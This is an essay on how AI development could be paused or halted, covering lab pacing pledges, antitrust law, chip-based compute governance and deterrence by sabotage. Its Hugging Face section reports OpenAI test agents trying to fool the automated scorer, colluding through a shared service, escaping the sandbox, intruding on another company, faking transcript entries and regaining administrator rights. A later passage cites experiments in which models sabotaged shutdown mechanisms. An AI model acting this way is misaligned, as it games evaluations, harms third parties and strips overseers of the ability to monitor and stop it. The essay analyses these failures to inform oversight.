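A significant lead is the most restrictive of these conditions. Only one lab can have it at a time, so if all of them copied Anthropic's rule, at most one would have to pause, and perhaps none while the leaders are only a few months apart. The condition about a careful rival may also fail to stop a lab because, as Felstead observes, each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

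In the companies' defence, an unconditional promise is worth very little if a lab drops it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic held Mythos back for months while it believed it was ahead, which is roughly what its present rule describes. It then delayed its next training run in November, though no known clause required it to. A conditional promise could also be effective if an outsider judged whether its condition was met. Each company now judges its own lead and has billions of dollars at stake in the answer.

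### "Pacing the Frontier" and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the means to slow down, in case that ever became necessary. Someone could therefore sign it without thinking that the time to slow down had come. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further and reported that the signatories had urged the US government to slow AI down, but the phrase it quotes is about developing tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

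OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Altman said it had helped shape the wording. In the endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". It said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but it did not commit to stopping anything.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that an equally badly behaved but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them,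 but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

He was not asking for a halt. Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training continues. His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who accepted it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators have started work, with less access than promised |
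| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies | Nobody in detail, though several chief executives supported pacing | No known agreement between labs |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The US and China agreed to talk about AI, not to slow it | An incident hotline, but no limits |

In a post printed in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and accepted the evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports that Hassabis supported it too. He also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's development.

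Chief executives never fully agreed. Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei and Altman, as did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a race for market share is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

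Labs have gone further with the evaluators than with any other part of the plan. Evaluators matter here because they could tell one lab whether another had really stopped, but their independence is disputed. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR, another evaluator, receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A rival deciding whether to stop would want an inspector it had helped choose.

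Verification also needs something to measure. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next. They suggested measuring these levels by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different labs calculate perplexity differently, so two labs that agreed to stop at the same perplexity could stop at different levels of ability.

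Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the essay also called for common standards, so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei wants Congress to impose such standards. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. If breaking them had no consequences, OpenAI's proposal would work only among labs that already prefer to stop together.

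### May competitors agree to slow down?

The obvious solution, a joint pause by rival labs, is legally risky under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

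*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says a safety argument is unlikely to save a pause that a court has classed as illegal *per se*. Even the rule of reason might not help. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because cheap engineering endangered the public. The court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, in which private plaintiffs can win three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

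How much of this risk a lab runs depends on the design of the pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the other developers hear about it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet set safety thresholds. They describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal exposure of each:

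| Version | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other labs | High |
| Shared auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real |
| Legal duty | A statute | Largely gone |

The features that make a pause credible therefore also carry the most legal risk. A lab needs commitments, notices, inspections and penalties before it can trust a rival, but a prosecutor would use them to prove that an agreement existed. EU law raises a similar problem because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, although it allows exemptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers.

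Labs can still cooperate in some ways under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research ventures, and Holland & Knight advises that courts would view joint investment in safety research, with each lab setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. Official guidance is limited. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and said they would proceed "on a case-by-case basis". They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

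Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and suggests government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. Mediation alone may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case that oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol gained no immunity from officials' knowledge or tacit approval. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the article on the November essays, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

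Opponents of a waiver have a point, because a court looking at an agreement to slow down would have trouble telling whether the labs made it for safety or for money. In the two-lab game, both labs prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, whether the extra 2 comes from a safer world or from money they no longer have to spend on competing. According to UA.News, the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the labs financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors could see profits sooner. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead, who wants a narrow mechanism for safety, also opposes a general exemption.

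Without an agreement, each lab could still announce what would make it stop, let evaluators in, publish their findings, and decide for itself how to respond to the other labs. American courts don't treat parallel conduct as an agreement without further evidence, though public statements that look like an invitation to collude can attract an investigation. If the labs are in a stag hunt, these steps might be enough for one lab's halt to lead to another's. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty for any lab that continues, and they can't safely write that into a contract with each other.

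## When does a halt fail although someone has the power to order it?

A developer may have the right and the means to stop its own system and still fail to stop it. Somebody has to notice the problem and work out whose system is causing it. Someone with authority then has to order a halt to every running copy in time to prevent the harm.

Perez uses an escalator accident to illustrate the gap between being able to stop a machine and doing so. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use in an emergency. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

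### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by running them as agents in a closed environment, without the safeguards that its customers' models have. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because according to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Flaws in that service also let them reach the internet, where they found exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

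Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had detected the break-in largely with its own AI tools. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

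OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | Suspicious network scans, which they traced to agents in the hacking test | Nothing |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the shared service | The service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
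| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network | The hacking tests then running |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | All further runs of the test, and most network access from the research environment |

On 27 June the staff knew whose agents these were and could have ended the run, but the on-call responders advised that this was "not required". Their judgement is easier to understand because a test of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like an attack. However, they had also seen the agents messaging each other and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test.

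The stop on 5 July failed for a different reason. Staff repaired the known flaws and restarted the tests, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

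The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 on 19 July, a little over eight days later. A faster off-switch would have made little difference, because only five and a half hours of that delay, about 3%, came after the alert on 19 July. The alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own network, and staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

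### Who could have stopped what

OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time without anyone else's consent. Hugging Face could only protect its own systems, which it did by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about whose agents these were. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The four days that OpenAI is often said to have needed are counted from Hugging Face's public disclosure, so they exclude the intrusion and the three days after it ended.

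The agents stored stolen data in an account on an outside storage service and ran code on a machine that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company. The storage service could have closed the account, and Modal could have shut down the machine. Either step would have hindered the agents but would not have stopped the tests that produced them.

Hugging Face's defence may also get slightly too much credit. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why these runs ended. They confirmed from their records that the remaining agents lost access on 13 July, but Hugging Face might have faced a much longer attack if the runs that ended on 12 July had continued.

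What the agents had left behind also remained after those runs ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI then had to find every copy of the models. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using this family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. The process took nine days, although OpenAI owned every copy and wanted to stop them all.

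The agents had also tampered with some records that a decision to halt would rely on. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or outputs in about 7% of their roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, and the setup steps remained visible. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the company means different logs.

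Most of the evidence about the missed chances comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers agreed with the company on seven questions, none of which covered how it had responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read came from that week. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

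OpenAI has since been building tools that stop every test of a given type at once, and says it will clarify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but on 27 June an alert did reach people who could have stopped the test. OpenAI addresses that failure to stop the test more directly with its newer rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly rule out a serious alarm.

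### When the weights are out of reach

OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights. If an agent or an outside hacker had copied the weights to a machine elsewhere, the stolen model would have kept running after OpenAI shut down its own copies.

Customers can use a hosted model only while the developer, or a distributor working with it, keeps the service running. Anthropic could therefore withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone within five hours of the government's letter. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same decision would have closed only its own service. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using the model and removed any shutdown feature from its software.

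Five hours is also long enough to copy a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Someone could download it in about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer needs every holder's cooperation to halt its use. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting them when asked. The chance that all 1,000 do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A developer can withdraw its licence and sue a company that keeps using the model, but no court can establish that no copies remain. Perez adds that a model's capabilities can persist in versions that other people have trained further.

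Theft may leave fewer copies than publication, and the police might recover them if they act quickly. But the developer may not learn of the theft for months, and the thief can pass the weights on in the meantime. Whether a large model was stolen or published, whoever holds it still needs many chips to run it at scale, so a cloud provider might be able to stop some uses. The developer can still stop its own service and withhold later models, but it never regains the power to stop this one. That is a serious problem if the model is harmful, though it also protects users of a harmless model against a mistaken order.

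### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of a working halt, and divides the problem into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | OpenAI's position on 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What anyone can interrupt, where, how fast and with what side effects | It could end the run |
| Interruption authority | Who may order the stop, and over whose objection | It owned the test, though it later saw a need to clarify who decides |
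| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough to justify a stop | Staff judged the evidence insufficient |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts | The responders' findings did not lead senior staff to see the danger |

The last two dimensions explain most of what went wrong. Oil refineries have had a similar problem, where the people who see a danger aren't always the ones allowed to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Even when a stop is mandatory, people may not carry it out. Perez cites a study which found that pilots abandoned the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they are supposed to do so every time.

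A capable AI system might also resist a halt. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, although resistance was only about 16% in a test built from more realistic situations. He distinguishes a model from the program that carries out its requests. A model can produce a command to copy a file, but the program has to execute it, so somebody can stop the agent by revoking the program's access. This works only if the agent cannot change the access controls, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly gained administrator rights.

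### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

Perez tested his theory on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them independently for the other 1,400. He then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

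| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Perez does not count an apology, a later repair or a lawsuit as a stop. His rules also exclude a withdrawal after the harm was complete, but he seems to apply this unevenly. He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian as a stop, but he classes a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots, days after one hit a child, as "nothing". A stricter reading would push the share of cases without a stop above 80%.

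In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means or power to stop the incident and didn't. The other 632 could have been stopped in principle, but Perez classifies them as having a legal or technical gap. The gap is legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use, and technical if somebody would first have had to build the means.

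| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Among incidents involving agentic systems, a category that overlaps with these types of harm, authority was missing in 5 and technical capacity in 30. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only 6 involved software agents like OpenAI's. The Hugging Face intrusion, which came after Perez's sample, doesn't fit the agentic pattern well because OpenAI had both the authority and the means to end the tests. It looks more like the 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop.

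The legal share also depends on how Perez classifies deepfakes and other fabricated content that spreads through online platforms. He counts these cases as legal gaps because no law required a remedy that worked across borders, though he acknowledges that reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible. Someone who gave that limit more weight would classify many of these cases as technical.

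The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is chance, since two coders who both usually answer "nothing" will often match. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. These scores imply that chance alone would have produced about 63% and 41% agreement. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. When he rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed the coding of five. His main results hold when he keeps only the incidents on which both models agreed, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

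#### Rare catastrophes

The database can't be used to estimate how often people stop dangerous AI systems, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be reported. It is even less useful for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. If one incident in every 1,000 were a disaster caused by an AI system that nobody could control, a random sample of 1,213 incidents would still have about a 30% chance of containing no such disaster. The real sample is also far from random. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are overrepresented. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop, a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators tried to correct it.

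Perez warns that a more capable future system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, and may avoid only that. Reported incidents could then fall either because AI had become safer or because people had become worse at noticing when to stop it.

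## What would it take to halt dangerous training everywhere?

A government cannot give orders to a foreign laboratory that has its own chips, engineers and electricity. The United States could probably halt most of the world's frontier training, since most AI chips are in American data centres, but China's developers would carry on. China could do even less about OpenAI or Google. A worldwide halt would need at least these two governments to cooperate, and it would fail once anyone else could train a dangerous model without them.

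Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window*, an August paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whether governments could still halt dangerous training everywhere if they came to want to. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause large-scale harm, substantially help somebody build a model that could, or be modified into either kind. A model that only does AI research could therefore qualify even if it couldn't hurt anybody itself.

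### Why the proposals start with chips

Training a frontier model takes ideas, data, skilled people and chips. Ideas and data can cross a border in an email, and people can take a plane. Chips are easier to control because few companies can make them:

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design the chip | Nvidia and Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Build the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
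| Make the chip | TSMC, for most advanced designs | Taiwan |
| Make the fast memory that sits beside it | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

An inspector at each of the few plants that make advanced chips could record every chip and its buyer. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold.

Large clusters are hard to hide. By one estimate, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so a cluster that size shows up in electricity records and satellite images.

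The Dutch government already uses its control over ASML's export licences to keep the company from shipping EUV machines to China. But SMIC, China's largest chip maker, has made AI chips for Huawei with older machines, so the restriction has slowed China's production of AI chips without stopping it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a more drastic use of the supply chain, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify it, because satellites and electricity records show whether a chip plant is running. The paper suggests one state might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, presumably by force, since the plants are in several countries. Existing clusters would keep working, so a moratorium would help only if the world had not yet built enough compute to train a dangerous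 model. The paper cites forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

### A limit on training, and how states would check it

MIRI's fullest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It leaves many details to later negotiation, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Barnett's summary, the participating states would:

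- ban training runs above a set number of operations;
- move every cluster above a certain size into declared data centres;
- monitor the chips there for prohibited training and for tampering;
- track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres;
- restrict research that would make the limit useless;
- enforce all this at home and let other states verify it.

The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) still prefer it to tests of the model's abilities. Tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, they argue, and officials can apply a compute limit before the model exists. They mention two commonly proposed figures, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

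The two figures are poorly matched. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Even the 758 H100s that the US rule on rented chips allows could do it in just over a year. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵, inspectors would have to watch clusters more than a hundred times smaller than the second figure.

Chips could enforce some of this. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that caps the number of operations, connects only to a fixed group of other chips, or stops working until its owner obtains a new licence. Someone would have to decide how many parties must approve such a licence. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring built into chips as low in technological readiness, meaning that it has no working prototype or that important parts of it are still undefined. They give their highest rating to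 periodic inspections, tracking of chip shipments and controls on whole data centres. An early agreement would therefore depend more on these measures than on mechanisms built into chips.

If states don't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. That would also end the chips' permitted uses, so states would give up much more by agreeing. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a missile is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run, which may use the same building and chips as a permitted one.

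A state also has to expect consequences if it cheats. Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure and, in extreme cases, military force. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to enforce the rules against others. I find this too optimistic, because a leader who fears dangerous AI might fear war with a nuclear power more.

### New training, further training and use

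States can restrict the training of new models, the further training of existing ones, and the running of models. These activities require very different amounts of hardware. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Further training usually needs less compute than the original run, and someone who downloads open weights can skip the original run.

In practice, each restriction would require roughly this from the states involved:

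| | New training | Further training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Monitor most of the world's AI chips, including military ones | Also guard its companies' weights | Check what runs on small clusters too |
| China | Open data centres and chip plants to inspectors | Also stop the release of weights that others could make dangerous | The same checks at home |
| Taiwan | Report advanced chips and their buyers | Report smaller orders too | Little, once the chips have left |
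| Netherlands | Control and track chip-making machines | Little more | Little more |
| Other states with chips | Admit inspectors and stop smuggling | Search smaller sites | Search almost everywhere |

Barnett wants states to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Deleting the model afterwards would not reassure a rival, since ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips and nobody has found a way to prove that all are gone. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist a shutdown, even extreme measures such as switching off the internet might fail.

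His plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That assumption looks weaker after METR's finding that AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If today's models can already substantially help build a dangerous successor, they meet his definition, and an agreement would have to cover their use from the start.

### Who could block the agreement, and who could break it

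The United States and China can each block an agreement by refusing to join. Barnett expects neither to restrain itself for long without confidence that the other is doing the same. Either could also break the agreement later, for example by keeping chips at a military site closed to inspectors. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban takes effect, so talking about an agreement could make it harder to verify.

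Taiwan and the Netherlands could each weaken an agreement, but neither could stop training on existing chips. If Taiwan refused to share TSMC's records, inspectors would lose their best source on new chips. If the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines freely, more countries could eventually make advanced chips outside the agreement. Taiwan could also refuse to export new chips, but China might respond with force, and a US–China war would probably end any chance of an agreement.

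Barnett assumes that Washington and Beijing could each bring in their allies. Taiwan complicates that plan because China claims it as its own territory and would object to a treaty that treated it as a state. Inspectors could perhaps work through TSMC instead. South Korea and Japan also matter because they supply memory, materials and equipment.

A state with few chips could still break the agreement by hosting smuggled hardware or foreign researchers. One small state that refuses inspection may not matter, but several with thousands of chips each could.

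The United States has started to organise part of the supply chain for other reasons. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the ten countries behind a November declaration on protecting technology and supply chains. They include South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The declaration concerns secure supply and contains no known limit on training.

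### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make a worldwide halt harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; the training of a dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive on their own |
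| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many sites; failed limits on research; economic and public dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The developments also make each other worse. Untracked chips matter more if developers learn to train across distant sites, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need to hide.

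The most important estimates he cites are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. A server with eight H100s can perform about 10²³ in a year, a thousandth of that. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a year's work on that server will be enough to train the model in a little over six years from now. If it falls sixtyfold, that will take about 20 months. Planners need to know which rate is closer to the truth to design a sensible inspection system.

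Barnett also expects no clear warning before governments lose the option to halt training. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they don't know what a model will be able to do until they train it. He concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that little time is left, and he gives no probability or date. His case is stronger for measures that would be useful even if there is more time, such as tracking where chips are.

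He recommends putting location trackers that owners can't switch off into the next generation of chips. He also recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent from large data centres instead, and keep chip-making machines out of countries that would refuse inspection. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips abroad partly works against the proposal to replace direct sales with renting, because it gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to acquire their own chips.

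### Would better algorithms and hidden clusters defeat it?

A fixed limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than before. This keeps the limit meaningful for large clusters, but the limit eventually covers hardware that ordinary businesses own.

MIRI's researchers would therefore slow the research itself. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, and suggests officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. This approach is reasonable while people do the research, but interviewing researchers won't achieve much if AI systems do it.

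Developers might also spread a run over many small sites. To perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, they would need about 7,900 H100s. If inspectors ignored clusters of up to 100 chips, developers would need 79 hidden sites. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, eight sites would be enough.

Barnett replies that states could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or use their intelligence agencies. He admits that a lower threshold would mean more intrusive searches and that a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding one of 79 sites and following its connections, but eight sites would be much harder to catch.

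### What if China makes its own chips?

US restrictions give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which weakens the bottleneck the whole plan relies on. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it developed its own. He thought China was probably "many years behind". He is not a neutral judge, but the small number of orders suggests that Beijing will accept worse chips for a while to depend less on American ones.

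If China joined the agreement, inspectors could monitor its chip plants along with everyone else's. If it stayed outside, its domestic production would be a much bigger problem, since foreign suppliers would gradually lose their influence over China. Barnett replies that advanced chip-making is still one of the world's most complicated industrial processes. That difficulty would slow China down, though perhaps not enough for a halt that has to last decades.

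### A halt could concentrate power too

The same system that lets governments verify a halt could let them decide who may use advanced AI. A government could use chip records to watch political opponents or to protect a favoured company from competitors. Two governments that control the permitted data centres might keep the benefits for themselves and call excluding everyone else a safety measure.

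Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. But they argue that governments would have to intrude much further if they waited until dangerous models were widespread, and that unrestricted AI could also concentrate power through surveillance. They also want a halt to be reversible once AI is safe.

The reply is most convincing for a limit on large clusters, which affects few people. It is less convincing for tracking researchers or restricting home computers, and an agreement may come to include both as algorithms improve. No inspection system can guarantee that the governments running it will later give up that power, especially if they alone decide when AI has become safe.

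### Could one state stop another by sabotage?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with hacking and eventually attacking its data centres. They argue that this threat already exists because such projects are easy to disrupt.

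A threat is a conditional power to halt, because it stops a project only if the rival gives in. A state can carry out sabotage without anybody's consent, but the rival can repair the damage or resume elsewhere, like the developer that escaped a regulator by moving between two data centres. One attack mostly delays the project, and a lasting halt would require attacks for as long as the rival kept trying.

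Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers could recover even faster from a lost model, because they can copy weights in minutes and centrifuges take months to build. Destroying a data centre would set them back further, particularly if they couldn't buy new chips.

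Deterrence also requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is easy to recognise, but the crucial step in an AI project might be a better algorithm that outsiders never hear about. An attacker could therefore start a conflict over a harmless project, or wait for proof and act too late. The rival may also respond to the threat by hiding its work, scattering its clusters and rushing to finish before an attack.

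The most serious objection is that the target may retaliate. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, so leaders might not believe a threat to carry one out. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce the danger to civilians but could also make an attack more tempting.

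Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. An agreement with declared data centres and inspectors would give states at least some shared evidence of what counts as a violation.

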